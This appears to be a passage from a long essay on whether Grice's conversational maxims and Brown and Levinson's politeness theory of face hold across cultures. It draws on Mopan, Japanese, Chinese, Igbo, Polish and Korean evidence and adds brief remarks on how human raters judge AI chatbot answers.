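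On its own, this need not affect how people understand each other. Many legal systems punish a shop for selling contaminated food even if the shopkeeper didn't know, and people in those countries can still tell accidents from crimes. But Danziger also finds that traditional Mopan do not interpret a falsehood figuratively even when everyone present knows it is false. This is harder to reconcile with Grice's account of irony, in which hearers look for another meaning when a remark is plainly false. If Mopan listeners don't do this, they do not use the maxim of quality as Grice thought hearers do.

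Meibauer, in *"Western" Grice?*, replies that a universal rule against saying what one believes to be false is compatible with social and cultural variation. That seems right about blame, since a community can decide whether to excuse mistakes, but the reply less clearly answers the point about figurative speech. Mopan listeners might miss the ironic meaning, or they might grasp it and still object to the falsehood, and only the first would count against the maxim as an inferential principle. People's views about how talk works may also differ from how they listen, so recordings of how Mopan listeners respond to obvious falsehoods in conversation would be better evidence than their general views about lying.

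The Trobriand and Mopan cases also differ from English habits in opposite directions. A Trobriander can disown an insult by saying they didn't mean it, while a Mopan speaker can be blamed for a false statement they sincerely believed. There is no single non-Western attitude to truth that a developer could add to rating criteria.

### How people fix misunderstandings

Fieldworkers who look for departures from Grice's maxims are likely to find some. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested whether a basic part of conversation, what people do when they have not heard or understood something, is the same everywhere.

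The researchers filmed informal conversations between relatives and friends in 12 languages from eight language families. Five were distantly related European languages. The rest included Siwu in Ghana, Cha'palaa in Ecuador, Murrinh-Patha in northern Australia, Argentine Sign Language, and Yélî Dnye, spoken on an island in the same province of Papua New Guinea as the Trobriands. In 48.5 hours of conversation, the team found 2,053 places where someone signalled a problem with what another person had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

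Speakers of all 12 languages used the same three types of signal, which made up 92 per cent of cases on average.

| Type | Example | What the first speaker usually does | Average length of the signal, in written characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeats what they said | 3.7 |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Repeats or clarifies one part | 10.4 |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | Confirms it | 13.0 |

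People also chose between the types for similar reasons. The estimated chance that a signal would be an open request was 39 per cent under ordinary conditions, 78 per cent if there was noise, and 76 per cent if the listener was busy with something else. Some languages had more open requests overall than others, but these conditions affected all of them in the same way.

Saying "Huh?" takes the least effort but leaves most of the clarifying to the other person. People nevertheless tended to make the most specific request they could. On average, the request and the reply together were about as long as the utterance that caused the problem. Dingemanse and colleagues see some altruism in this. They may be right, but asking "Who?" also gets the answer sooner than asking "Huh?"

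The study is strong evidence that people everywhere work together to make sure they understand each other. The trick Besnier described on Nukulaelae relies on this cooperation, since a gossip who leaves out a name can count on someone asking "Who?"

However, the study doesn't show that people everywhere think they should be informative. When a Zinacantec says "I'm going nowhere", the neighbour understands every word, so there is no problem of hearing or understanding to fix. Dingemanse and colleagues also recorded only relatives and friends, while Haviland's examples come mainly from talk between households. People who willingly repeat themselves for relatives may still tell strangers very little.

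### The case for universal reasoning

Levinson, one of the researchers on the repair study, had proposed in 2006 that humans share an "interaction engine", a set of abilities and motives for dealing with other people that does not depend on any particular language. These include working out others' intentions and coordinating with them. In his account, local customs build on these abilities in different ways. The findings on repair fit this proposal well.

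Von Fintel and Matthewson (2008), in *Universals in semantics*, make a similar claim about Grice's maxims. They take the maxims to spell out what it means to use language rationally. Since they see no reason to think some communities are less rational than others, they expect the maxims to apply everywhere. Their argument is mainly about what we should expect to find, although they also cite studies that used Grice's principles to explain meanings in Yélî Dnye and Navajo. They knew of only one attempt to argue the opposite, Keenan's; Senft's article came out the same year.

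The same reasoning can lead English and Japanese listeners to different conclusions. If someone says in English, "This is Andrew's brother Peter", nobody infers that the speaker doesn't know which of them is older. In Japanese, the usual words for a brother are *ani* (older brother) and *otooto* (younger brother). A less common word, *kyoodai*, leaves the order open, so a speaker who introduces someone as Takashi's *kyoodai* suggests that he or she doesn't know who is older. Listeners in both languages compare what the speaker said with what the speaker would normally have said, but the normal choice is different in each language.

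Norms of conduct can enter the reasoning similarly. Von Fintel and Matthewson quote the linguist Georgia Green, who suggests that speakers also follow principles such as avoiding blame, not making people uncomfortable and keeping a social advantage. What counts as blame, discomfort or advantage depends on the culture. Green's principles would cover the Malagasy examples and most of Haviland's.

A theory that explains unhelpful speech by local goals could explain any case if researchers can add a new goal whenever a speaker is unhelpful. But it also makes a testable prediction that listeners who know the local goals will take them into account, as Haviland's Zinacantecs do when they hear that the flowers "sold a little". It would count against the theory if listeners could not do this in their own community, or if Mopan listeners could not see irony.

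Terkourafi and Ameka (2019), in *What if…?*, object more generally that theories of pragmatics depend too much on Western ideas about communication, and that researchers use the speech of non-Western communities mainly to test those theories. The objection applies to much of this debate, including work by Grice's critics. Senft and Danziger both begin with a maxim and ask whether it holds in the place they studied. Even the study of repair, which sampled languages from five continents, tested proposals based on English conversation. It could have shown that those proposals were wrong, but it was less likely to reveal something important that English speakers don't do.

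Researchers could also apply Trobriand categories to English. They would first ask whether speakers vouch for what they say, and would class many English remarks as *sopa*, including "we must have lunch", most birthday speeches and a good deal of advertising. English speakers can also announce that they are speaking truthfully, by saying "I'm serious" or swearing an oath in court. Senft cites the linguist John Haiman, who found that what people in the United States say in everyday conversation is often quite different from what they mean. The English norm may be less strict than it first appears, and closer to the Trobriand one.

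The objection is a good reason not to treat Grice's four maxims as a complete list of what matters in conversation. It weakens less the evidence that people everywhere notice when they have not understood, and infer more than the words say. That evidence is strong, and the Mopan reports on figurative speech are the main reason to doubt it. Communities also differ in what they think speakers owe one another, including whether people must stand by a casual remark, tell a neighbour where they are going, or answer for an honest mistake.

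Rating criteria mostly concern obligations of this kind. Some criteria may not match any community's norms. For example, OpenAI instructs raters to mark down false statements without mentioning whether the model could have known better. A rater who follows these instructions judges a chatbot's mistakes much as Danziger says the Mopan judge a neighbour's, even if the rater would readily forgive a friend for the same error.

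## What is face, and how does it explain indirect speech?

A passenger in Queensland who wants a lift may ask only "You going to town?", and a Zinacantec who has come to ask for something begins by saying there is nothing to say. Both speakers are less informative and less clear than they could be. The best-known explanation comes from the anthropologist Penelope Brown and the linguist Stephen Levinson, who argued in *Universals in language usage* (1978) that people everywhere have a public self-image, or face, that others can damage, and that much indirect speech is a way of limiting the damage. They reissued the study in 1987 as a book, *Politeness*, with a new introduction on the research it had prompted.

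### Goffman's idea of face

Brown and Levinson took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described it in a 1955 essay, "On Face-Work". Goffman's *Interaction Ritual* (1967) explains that whatever people say and do in an encounter implies a view of the situation and of everyone in it, including themselves. He called this their line. A person's face is the positive social value they claim by taking that line.

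A surgeon who talks confidently about an X-ray claims to be competent. If a colleague then points out that the X-ray is upside down, the surgeon is in what Goffman called wrong face, because the mistake doesn't fit the line the surgeon was taking. People can also be out of face, when they have no suitable line ready. "Losing face" covers both cases, as well as the visible embarrassment that may follow. "To give face", a phrase Goffman took from Chinese usage, means to arrange for someone to take a better line than they could have taken alone, as a host might by mentioning a shy guest's prize.

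Because face depends on how other people treat a person, Goffman described it as "only on loan to him from society". People must live up to the face they claim and go to some lengths to protect the faces of others. They therefore tend to accept one another's lines for the time being, even when they privately disagree. Goffman noted that some street sellers exploit this by taking a line that will be discredited unless the customer buys, so the customer pays to spare them embarrassment.

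People do not protect every face equally. Goffman quotes a book on the British civil service in which an eminent official says that nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings if the public interest requires the clerk's removal. But the official calls the feelings of a Permanent Secretary, the head of a department, "a principal element in the situation".

Goffman compared the study of face-saving to the study of traffic rules, which show how people avoid collisions but not where they are going. Maintaining face is usually a condition of a conversation, not its purpose. Brown and Levinson kept this idea in their theory, in which people want something else, such as a lift, and have to get it without harming anyone's face too much.

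### Two wants and the acts that threaten them

Brown and Levinson divided face into two wants. Positive face is the want to be approved of, or more exactly, for at least some other people to find one's own wants desirable. Negative face is the want of every competent adult to act without being impeded by others. Ignoring someone threatens their positive face, while taking up their afternoon threatens their negative face.

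Watts (2009), a linguist at the University of Bern, argues that Brown and Levinson's account of face significantly changes Goffman's idea. Goffman's face arises in a particular encounter and lasts only as long as the others present support it, whereas Brown and Levinson's two wants belong to individuals, who bring them to every conversation. Goffman defined face in terms of approved attributes, which is much closer to positive face than to negative face. Critics from Japan, China and elsewhere have since objected to negative face in particular.

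A face-threatening act is one that by its nature conflicts with one of these wants. It can threaten the speaker's face as well as the hearer's.

| | Threatens positive face | Threatens negative face |
|---|---|---|
| The hearer's | Criticism, disagreement, interruption, boasting | Orders, requests, advice, reminders, offers |
| The speaker's | Apologies, confessions | Thanks, accepting an offer, reluctant promises |

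Some of the acts listed here are usually kind but can still threaten face. An offer presses the hearer to accept or refuse, and accepting may create a debt. Thanking someone acknowledges such a debt. A compliment can threaten negative face. If you admire a neighbour's coat, the neighbour may feel some pressure to guard it or give it to you.

One act can also threaten more than one want. Asking for a lift imposes on the driver, and a refusal may suggest that the passenger isn't worth the trouble.

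### Five ways to ask for a lift

According to Brown and Levinson, a speaker considering a face-threatening act has five options. The list below orders them from least to most protective of the hearer's face, using the example of someone who wants a lift to the station.

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement ("bald on record") | "Drive me to the station." |
| Positive politeness | "You'll run me to the station, won't you, mate?" |
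| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to ask, but you couldn't drop me at the station, could you?" |
| Hint ("off record") | "My train goes in twenty minutes and there isn't a taxi anywhere." |
| Silence | The speaker says nothing and walks. |

People speak plainly when face matters less than speed, as in "Watch out!", or when the act benefits the hearer, as in "Your headlights are on!" Speakers using positive politeness treat the hearer as a friend whose wants they share. Brown and Levinson list 15 ways to do this, including joking, giving compliments, avoiding disagreement and using the language of a shared group, such as "mate". Optimism is also a form of positive politeness, because the speaker assumes that a friend will help.

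Negative politeness does nearly the reverse, by showing reluctance to intrude. Pessimism is now polite, because "you couldn't, could you?" makes it easier for the driver to refuse. The speaker can also apologise, hedge, make the favour sound small, or leave people out of the sentence. A notice that reads "Spitting will not be tolerated" names neither the person giving the order nor the person who might spit.

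When the speaker only hints, the driver has to infer the request. "There isn't a taxi anywhere" would be an odd thing to tell someone with a car unless it was relevant to what the driver might do, so the driver works out what the speaker wants in the way Grice described. But the driver can reply "How annoying" and leave, and the speaker can deny having asked for anything.

Brown and Levinson's theory therefore depends on Grice's maxims. Ten of their 15 kinds of hint, including understatement, irony and metaphor, invite the hearer to draw an implicature. The other five, such as being vague or leaving a sentence unfinished, break the maxim of manner. Hearers notice when a speaker departs from the most efficient way of talking, and can infer that concern for face is a likely reason.

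Brown and Levinson use an imaginary Model Person to explain why people don't always hint, even though hints protect face well. The Model Person has face wants and can reason from goals to the best means of achieving them. Such a person would see that hints take effort and may fail, while a plain request is clear and can seem honest. Too much politeness is also risky. If you apologize three times when asking a close friend for a glass of water, the friend may wonder what is wrong. So the Model Person chooses an option that protects face only about as much as the act requires.

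### The weight of a threat

How much protection an act requires depends on three things, which Brown and Levinson combine in a formula:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

W is the weight of the threat. D is the social distance between the speaker, S, and the hearer, H. P is the hearer's power over the speaker, so it is high when an employee addresses a director and low when the director replies. R is how great an imposition people in that culture consider the act.

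The wording of a request can reflect any of these. *Asking for help*, a study of the language of requests, illustrates R with the opening "Would you mind perhaps just telling me". This is suitably cautious before a nosy question about someone's bank balance, but sounds strange if the speaker only wants to know the time. A pair of German sentences illustrates power. "Gib mir *bitte* das Geld zurück" asks for some money back, and replacing *bitte* ("please") with *bloß* turns the request into a threat.

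Suppose an employee needs the lift to the station and could ask either a friend or a senior manager from another office whom they have never met. The favour is the same, so R is 2 in both cases. D and P are both 1 for the friend, while D is 3 and P is 4 for the manager.

- Friend: W = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4
- Senior stranger: W = 3 + 4 + 2 = 9

With a weight of 4, the employee will probably use positive politeness or just ask. The theory predicts that at a weight of 9 the employee will choose a strategy further down the table, and will ask apologetically, hint, or walk to the station without asking.

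These numbers are only illustrative. Brown and Levinson give no units for distance or power, and no weight at which a speaker should switch from joking to apologising. They claim only that a heavier threat leads speakers to choose a more protective option.

An ordering is enough for the comparison above. The manager is more distant and more powerful than the friend and the favour is the same, so any sensible scale would give the manager the higher total. An ordering is not enough when one request ranks higher on some factors and lower on others. Suppose the employee wants to borrow the friend's car for a month, with an R of 7, or to ask the manager the time, with an R of 1. The totals are 9 for the friend and 8 for the manager. If we score the manager's power as 6 instead of 4, the manager's total rises to 10 and the prediction reverses. To predict such cases, researchers must measure how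 much each factor counts for the people they are studying.

Hearers can also use the formula in reverse. If a friend who normally just asks suddenly says "I'm terribly sorry, but I wonder if you could possibly do something for me", the hearer knows that D and P are low and concludes that R must be high. With the invented numbers, a request worded for a weight of 9 from someone whose D and P add up to 2 implies an R of 7. The hearer may instead conclude that the friendship has cooled. Speakers can exploit these inferences. A junior employee who calls the manager "mate" may be trying to reduce the distance between them or to insult the manager.

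### What Brown and Levinson claim is universal

Brown and Levinson studied three unrelated languages in detail: Tamil in southern India, English in the United States and England, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language spoken in Chiapas, Mexico. They found that speakers of all three build polite sentences in remarkably similar ways, added examples from other languages, and looked for a shared motive that could explain the similarity.

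They claim that three things are universal. All competent adults have both face wants and know that others have them too. These adults choose rationally among ways of speaking to get what they want, and they consider distance, power and the size of the imposition when choosing.

Communities may still judge the same relationship or favour differently. A manager may be a remote figure in one place and almost a colleague in another. Communities may also disagree about which acts threaten face. An offer of food may be trivial in one community and create a serious debt in another. They also differ in whose face they consider. Negative face belongs to competent adults, and a community may not fully consider the face of servants, children or outsiders.

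Parallels between unrelated languages are good evidence that politeness does not derive from one European tradition. Still, three languages are a small sample, and a theory that lets so much vary is hard to refute. If people in some community gave blunt orders to powerful strangers, a defender of the theory could reply that the community rates power and distance low. The theory can be tested properly only if researchers establish those ratings independently, before they look at how people speak.

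### Tests of the formula

Psychologists have mostly tested the formula by changing one factor at a time and seeing whether people's wording changes. The best-known comparison between cultures is Holtgraves and Yang's *Interpersonal underpinnings of request strategies* (1992). They asked people in the United States and South Korea what they would say in situations that differed in the hearer's power, the distance between speaker and hearer, and the size of the request. In both countries, requests generally became more polite as these factors increased, but the hearer's power affected the Koreans more than the Americans.

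The first result supports the claim that people in both countries attend to the same factors. The second fits the claim that the values people give those factors vary, although Brown and Levinson had not predicted that Koreans would give power a larger value.

Later studies found much the same difference. In *More Than Words*, Ambady, Koo and colleagues (1996) studied nonverbal behaviour as well as language, and found that Koreans' politeness depended more on the person they were addressing, while Americans' depended more on what they had to say. *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail requests of Korean and American corporate employees* (2017) used simulated work emails and found that the recipient's power outweighed familiarity more for the Korean employees than for the Americans.

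Moon, Uskul and Weick (2019), in *Cultural differences in politeness as a function of status relations*, compared emails written by Koreans and Britons. Koreans wrote more politely to a senior colleague than to a junior one, while Britons were equally polite to both. The two groups differed only when they wrote to a senior colleague, so the study does not show that Koreans are more polite than Britons in general, or that they prefer more polite language whoever is speaking.

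The formula can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that D and R are both 2 and that everyone gives a junior colleague a P of 1, so W is 5. If Koreans give a senior colleague a P of 4, their total rises to 8. If Britons give a senior colleague a P of 1 too, their total stays at 5. But we chose these values after seeing the result. If the Britons privately thought of the senior colleague as much more powerful and still wrote in the same way, that would count against the claim that speakers everywhere take power into account. (Some researchers have since put cultural differences of this kind into probabilistic models of polite speech.)

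The findings on distance fit the formula less well. In Baxter's *An investigation of compliance gaining as politeness* (1984), 155 people each imagined one of eight situations that varied in distance, power and the size of a request. They rated 32 tactics, based on Brown and Levinson's list, for politeness and for how likely they would be to use each one. People who imagined a close relationship favored more polite tactics than those who imagined a distant one, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Perhaps distance combines how well people know each other with how much they like each other. We may be careful of friends' feelings because we are fond of them, even if they would forgive us for being blunt.

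The order of the five options is also open to doubt. In *Indirectness and politeness in requests* (1987), the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka reported that Hebrew and English speakers both rated conventional requests like "Could you…?" as more polite than hints. A hint leaves the hearer to work out what the speaker wants, which is itself an imposition. Brown and Levinson ranked the options by how far they reduce the threat to face, so they could reply that a hint may be safer without sounding more polite. But if so, it is risky to treat indirectness as a measure of politeness.

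Even when the formula gives the right level of politeness, it doesn't predict which words people will choose. In *Why Koreans Are More Likely to Favor "Apology"*, Lee and Park had 224 people in the United States and Korea write an email asking for a favour, and gave 807 people questionnaires about a typical email of this kind. Koreans were more likely to favour an apology and Americans a thank-you. Brown and Levinson class both apologising and acknowledging a debt as negative politeness. So an American and a Korean could agree about how heavy a favour is, choose the same one of the five options, and still write noticeably different emails.

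### Leech's maxims of politeness

In *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983), the linguist Geoffrey Leech instead proposed a politeness principle to stand beside Grice's cooperative principle. Under its six maxims, speakers should play down burdens on the other person (tact) and benefits to themselves (generosity). They should praise others (approbation) and not themselves (modesty), and play down disagreement (agreement) and ill feeling (sympathy).

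Leech's maxims are useful for situations where nobody is asking for anything. Suppose a guest praises your cooking. Accepting the compliment follows the maxim of agreement but goes against the maxim of modesty. "Thank you, it's my grandmother's recipe" partly satisfies both. Members of a community that gives modesty more importance will turn down compliments that people elsewhere accept. Brown and Levinson can also describe the case, since accepting praise may threaten the speaker's face, but their formula has no separate term for modesty.

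The drawback is that a theorist can add another maxim for every new polite habit. Leech's later paper, *Politeness: West and East*, treats all the maxims as instances of one "super-maxim", under which polite speakers place a high value on what belongs to the other person and a low value on what belongs to themselves. This is a hypothesis about both Western and Eastern languages, with limited evidence.

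Brown and Levinson explain more than Leech does about why a person speaks differently to a friend and to a manager, while Leech says more about what politeness requires when kinds of courtesy conflict. Both theories propose a shared general principle that people apply differently in different places.

### Politeness from a machine

An AI system that answers questions often performs face-threatening acts. Its advice puts some pressure on users to act, and its corrections imply that they were wrong. In Brown and Levinson's theory, how it should word these acts depends on who is speaking to whom. But the reward model that scores its answers receives only the prompt and the answer, and many prompts reveal little about the user.

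The raters have to imagine the missing relationship. OpenAI told them, in borderline cases, to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This makes the speaker a stranger with less power than the hearer, so both D and P in the formula should be fairly high. But communities differ in how much deference a customer can expect. *Influence of Social Distance Expressed by Driving Support Agent's Utterance* applies the formula to an assistant in a car and makes the similar point that the same utterance can carry a different weight in each culture, because power and imposition vary between cultures.

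The Korean studies suggest that raters from different countries might disagree most when they picture a clear difference in status. This is only a guess, because the studies mainly examined how people word their own messages. A Korean employee who writes carefully to a director may not mind a blunt answer from a chatbot, and an American who writes casually to everyone may still dislike it when a chatbot corrects them.

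## Does the theory of face hold outside the West?

When writing emails, Koreans consider a senior colleague's rank more than Britons do, and Brown and Levinson's theory can explain this by giving power a higher value in Korea. From the mid-1980s, linguists working on Polish, Japanese, Chinese and Igbo raised objections that adjusting such values could not resolve. They doubted that people everywhere care much about negative face, the desire to act without interference, and they described polite speech that does not seem to soften any threat to face. Haugh (2005) lists more than a dozen critical studies, nearly all of which describe the theory's emphasis on autonomy as Anglo-American.

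### Saying in Japanese that today is Saturday

Nobody's face is at risk when someone remarks that it is Saturday. Yet a Japanese speaker can hardly say so without also showing how he or she stands towards the listener. In a 1988 paper, the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto gave three versions:

- *Kyoo wa doyoobi da*, which suits a close friend
- *Kyoo wa doyoobi desu*, which suits a stranger or a teacher
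- *Kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu*, which suits a customer in an expensive shop

All three mean "Today is Saturday". Only the word for "is" changes, and no version leaves the relationship open.

Brown and Levinson's theory suggests that politeness always softens a threat. If so, either every Japanese sentence threatens someone or these endings have another purpose. Matsumoto argued that they mark the speaker's rank relative to the listener. She drew on sociologists who describe Japanese people as group members first and individuals second, and concluded that protecting one's own territory "seems alien to Japanese".

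Two later papers used Brown and Levinson's own formula to defend them. Under the invented numbers used earlier for a senior stranger, distance and power alone give any remark a weight of 7. But as Pizziconi objects in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, this does not explain why a remark about Saturday should count as a threat at all.

A better defence may be that leaving out the polite ending threatens face. A student who says *da* to a professor risks giving offence, whatever the sentence is about. On this view, Japanese speakers do protect face, but face includes having one's rank recognised, which Brown and Levinson's definition of negative face leaves out.

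Sachiko Ide, another Japanese linguist, argued in 1989 that the theory covers only half of politeness. She called that half volition, in which the speaker chooses to joke, hedge or sound pessimistic to get a message accepted. The other half is *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment", which means recognising what one's place and the situation require and speaking accordingly. English has some *wakimae* too. A lawyer who calls a judge "Your Honour" is following a rule and has probably not weighed up a threat to anyone's face.

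Ide and her colleagues had earlier asked students in Japan and the United States how they would ask various people for a pen. The Japanese students agreed more closely on which wording suited which person. The researchers treated discernment and volition as universal parts of politeness, and claimed only that discernment matters more in Japanese and volition more in American English. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide traces the Japanese emphasis on discernment to a language rich in expressions that mark the speaker's attitude to the context, and to a sense of self that separates the ingroup from the outgroup.

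Rules and choices are hard to separate in practice. Pizziconi points out that Ide herself had described speakers using honorifics (polite forms such as *degozaimasu*) to distance themselves briefly or protect themselves from others. A couple who normally use plain forms might switch to polite ones during a quarrel, though no rule requires it.

Pizziconi also disputes Matsumoto's other main example, *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*. People say this when they meet someone, and it literally means something like "Please treat me favourably". Matsumoto classed it as a direct request, and so as an imposition, although it is clearly deferential. If Japanese speakers can show deference by imposing on someone, deference cannot consist in avoiding impositions.

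Pizziconi answers with evidence from grammar. Speakers normally use the humble verb form in this phrase only for acts that benefit the listener. A student can use it when offering to write down the class's email addresses for a teacher, but it would be odd in an offer to write the teacher an essay. *Doozo* also suits invitations better than requests. Adding *sumimasen* ("excuse me") to "open the window" makes it a request for a favour, while adding *doozo* makes it an invitation. Pizziconi concludes that the greeting treats the listener as someone important enough to grant favours. The listener usually replies that they are the one asking the favour. Treating each other this way is positive politeness, which Brown and Levinson's theory already covers.

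Territory is not really alien to Japanese either. Speakers can avoid claiming to know another person's state of mind by turning "You are too excited" into something like "Might you not be too excited?" They can also phrase a warning to stand back from a railway platform as a request. Pizziconi accepts that Brown and Levinson paid too little attention to fixed norms, but thinks Japanese speakers care about both kinds of face. In her view, communities differ in what counts as losing or gaining face, and in how openly speakers must attend to it.

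The reply is a good answer to the claim that Japanese speakers have no negative face, but a weaker answer to the Saturday example, which still shows that much polite language does not soften anything in the sentence.

### When pressing someone is polite

In a 1990 paper on modern Chinese, Yueguo Gu argued that Chinese speakers do not ordinarily find it intrusive when a host keeps repeating an invitation. Brown and Levinson held that offers threaten negative face, which implies that a host who offers three times should be ruder than one who offers once. In Gu's example, a guest declines a dinner invitation, saying it would be too much trouble. The host says it is no trouble and repeats the invitation, the guest declines again, and the host insists until the guest accepts. (Iranians have a comparable custom, *taarof*.) The host's persistence shows that the invitation is sincere, and the guest's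 refusals show that the guest is not greedy. Gu also described Chinese politeness as a moral norm that people criticise others for breaking, and not only as a way for speakers to achieve their goals.

In 1994, LuMing Mao made a related point about two Chinese words for face. *Mianzi* is the prestige a person has gained in the eyes of others, while *lian* is the respect due to someone of good character. A student might lose *mianzi* by failing an exam and *lian* by cheating on it. Neither word means a wish to be left alone. *Face and politeness phenomena in the changing China* similarly describes Chinese face as relational, communal, hierarchical and moral. This view of face is closer to Goffman's idea of a value on loan from society than to the private wants of Brown and Levinson's Model Person.

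In a 1992 study, Onuigbo Nwoye described the Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria as egalitarian, so his argument does not depend on rank. In his account, the Igbo care about the group's face as well as the individual's, and neighbours expect to share what they have. A person who asks for something will later be asked in turn. Requests, offers, thanks and even criticism are therefore seldom impositions, and speakers have little reason to soften them.

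These cases are strong evidence against a fixed list of face-threatening acts, but weaker evidence against negative face itself. Gu's host has to judge whether the guest is declining out of modesty or really has to leave. A host who kept someone from catching the last train home would probably seem inconsiderate in China too, though Gu's example does not test this.

The cases also do not separate East from West. Chen, who compares Chinese and English politeness, notes that English speakers also persist with offers. Leech and Larina, in *Politeness: West and East*, give the example "I won't take 'no' for an answer!" They also report that Russians press invitations harder than the British do. In one of their English examples, the speaker invites someone to a meal on Saturday, admits that it is short notice, and tells them not to worry if they have other plans. To a Russian this can sound insincere,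 as if the speaker would prefer a refusal. A Russian host is more likely to tell guests that they must come to a birthday party.

### English requests as a special case

In *Different cultures, different languages, different speech acts. Polish vs. English* (1985), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka showed that English restricts the imperative much more heavily than Polish and relies instead on questions and conditionals, such as "Would you like to sit down?" In one of her examples, the Polish host at a Polish organisation in Australia offers a distinguished Australian visitor the seat of honour with the words "Mrs Vanessa! Please! Sit! Sit!" The host means to be cordial, but in English the words could be addressed to a dog. Brown and Levinson would explain the English use of questions and conditionals by a universal want for freedom of action. Wierzbicka explained it by values particular to English-speaking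 societies, such as distance and tolerance, which she contrasted with Polish spontaneity and affection.

An English speaker might invite someone with "You wouldn't like to come out for dinner, would you?" In Polish, this would sound like a genuine question about what the person wants. A Polish imperative can be friendly because it takes the other person's willingness for granted, which is a sign of a good relationship.

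But Polish speakers do make polite requests with questions. Ogiermann (2009), in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, gave English, German, Polish and Russian speakers a written scenario that earlier researchers had often used. Speakers of all four languages mostly chose conventionally indirect requests, such as "Could you…?", but preferred different words and constructions to soften them. One scenario can't show how people talk at home, where Wierzbicka's argument is most convincing, but the results suggest that the Polish preference for imperatives depends on the occasion.

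### Are indirect requests more polite?

Whether people find less direct requests more polite is a separate question from the cultural objections. Brown and Levinson's order of strategies suggests that they do, but Hebrew and English speakers in Blum-Kulka's study both found "Could you…?" more polite than a hint. They also rated how indirect the requests were. Hints scored 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English, while conventional requests such as "Could you…?" scored only 3.0 and 2.7, much nearer the direct end. Speakers still considered plainly direct requests impolite, so the most polite wording was neither the most direct nor the least direct.

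"Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability. When Blum-Kulka showed people the sentence without any context, half of them said it could be either a question or a request. When she added "please", everyone took it as a request. Listeners who also know the situation hardly have to work out what the speaker means. Blum-Kulka thought such requests are polite because the speaker seems to leave the hearer a choice without making the request hard to understand.

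Americans rated hints as more polite than Israelis did. Blum-Kulka connects this with the Israeli ideal of *dugri* talk, straight speech that people associate with sincerity and solidarity. Brown and Levinson had allowed for something like this in 1978, when they wrote that open disapproval would threaten face less in a society with a norm of sincerity.

Blum-Kulka considered two explanations. Communities may differ in how much they value clarity, or clarity may be part of politeness everywhere. Two languages are too few to decide between these. In either case, the number of steps a listener must take to get from the words to the meaning is a poor measure of politeness.

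The measure works even worse for acts other than requests. Ogiermann's *On Apologising in Negative and Positive Politeness Cultures*, which compares English, Polish and Russian, points out that being more indirect doesn't make an apology more polite. For example, someone who has broken another person's window should say so.

### How people fill in a blank request

Much of the evidence on directness comes from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Blum-Kulka and colleagues in several countries began in the early 1980s. They gave people short written dialogues with one line missing. In one, a student needs to cook, but a flatmate has left the kitchen in a mess. The student's request is blank, and in the printed reply the flatmate agrees to clean up. In others, the request was to borrow lecture notes or get a lift. The team studied varieties of English, Canadian French, Danish,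 German, Hebrew and Russian, and later Argentinian Spanish. They coded each request on a nine-step scale of directness, from an imperative to a mild hint.

In the project's 1989 comparison of five languages, about 10 per cent of Australian English requests were direct, compared with about a third of the Hebrew ones and nearly 40 per cent of the Argentinian Spanish ones. German and Canadian French fell in between. Conventionally indirect requests were still the most common kind in all five languages, and hints were rare. Australians also added more softening phrases, such as "I was wondering if you could possibly", than speakers of Canadian French, Hebrew or Argentinian Spanish, according to a summary by CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota.

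The method gives everyone the same situation, which recordings of ordinary life rarely do. But people filling in a form have time to think, aren't facing anyone, and don't risk being refused a lift they need. They may write what they think they ought to say. The printed replies also granted the requests in advance, so no one had to deal with reluctance. When Leslie Beebe and Martha Cummings asked English teachers to help at a conference, some by telephone and some on paper, the written refusals used many of the same formulas as the spoken ones but were shorter and less elaborate. A single blank would also miss most of Gu's dinner invitation, where politeness depends on repeating the exchange three times.

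How people write requests may also be a poor guide to how polite they find them. *The art of requesting*, a modified repeat of Blum-Kulka's study, gave American English and German speakers six scenarios that varied in power and social distance. The two groups differed significantly in how polite they found some kinds of request, but the requests they produced showed no corresponding differences.

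### Differences of degree

In their 1987 introduction, Brown and Levinson answered some of the early criticism. They still held that the core idea of face is universal, but said that each society elaborates it in its own way, from the acts that threaten face to the personal styles that people admire. The introduction appeared before the papers by Matsumoto, Gu, Mao and Nwoye, but it anticipates some of their findings. Brown and Levinson had also written in 1978 that the application of their principles "differs systematically across cultures and within cultures".

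This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, but it also weakens its universal claim. If societies can differ on whether invitations or criticism threaten anyone, and on whether recognising rank matters more than freedom, the theory's only universal claim is that people care how others regard them and speak accordingly. That is probably true, but it doesn't predict how any particular person will word a request.

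In *Politeness: Is There an East-West Divide?* (2007), Leech concludes that there is no such divide. In his view, speakers of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean all follow the general principle behind his six maxims, but differ in how far they take it and on which occasions. In their later paper, Leech and Larina place "collective" and "individualist" cultures at different positions on one scale, with group values stronger in the East and individual values stronger in the West. They also reject the strict relativist view, arguing that if the practices of different societies had nothing in common, it would be meaningless to call them all politeness.

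This fits the evidence on invitations and compliments well. It fits discernment less neatly, because a language either requires speakers to mark their relationship to the listener in a sentence like "Today is Saturday" or doesn't. English speakers also mark relationships, as when they choose between "Hi, Kate" and "Dear Professor Jones", but they can usually remark on the weather without doing so. *The politeness bias and the society of strangers* argues that politeness theory has neglected how people sort one another into categories of social relation, and recommends starting from a community's own terms for those categories.

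### Whose norm?

Both sides in this debate speak of Japanese, Chinese or English politeness as if each were one thing. Gino Eelen objected to this in *A Critique of Politeness Theories* (2001). He pointed out that people usually call others polite or rude to praise, complain or win an argument, rather than as neutral observers, and that those they criticise often disagree. Theorists who treat a culture as a set of agreed norms have to dismiss one side of such disputes as mistaken.

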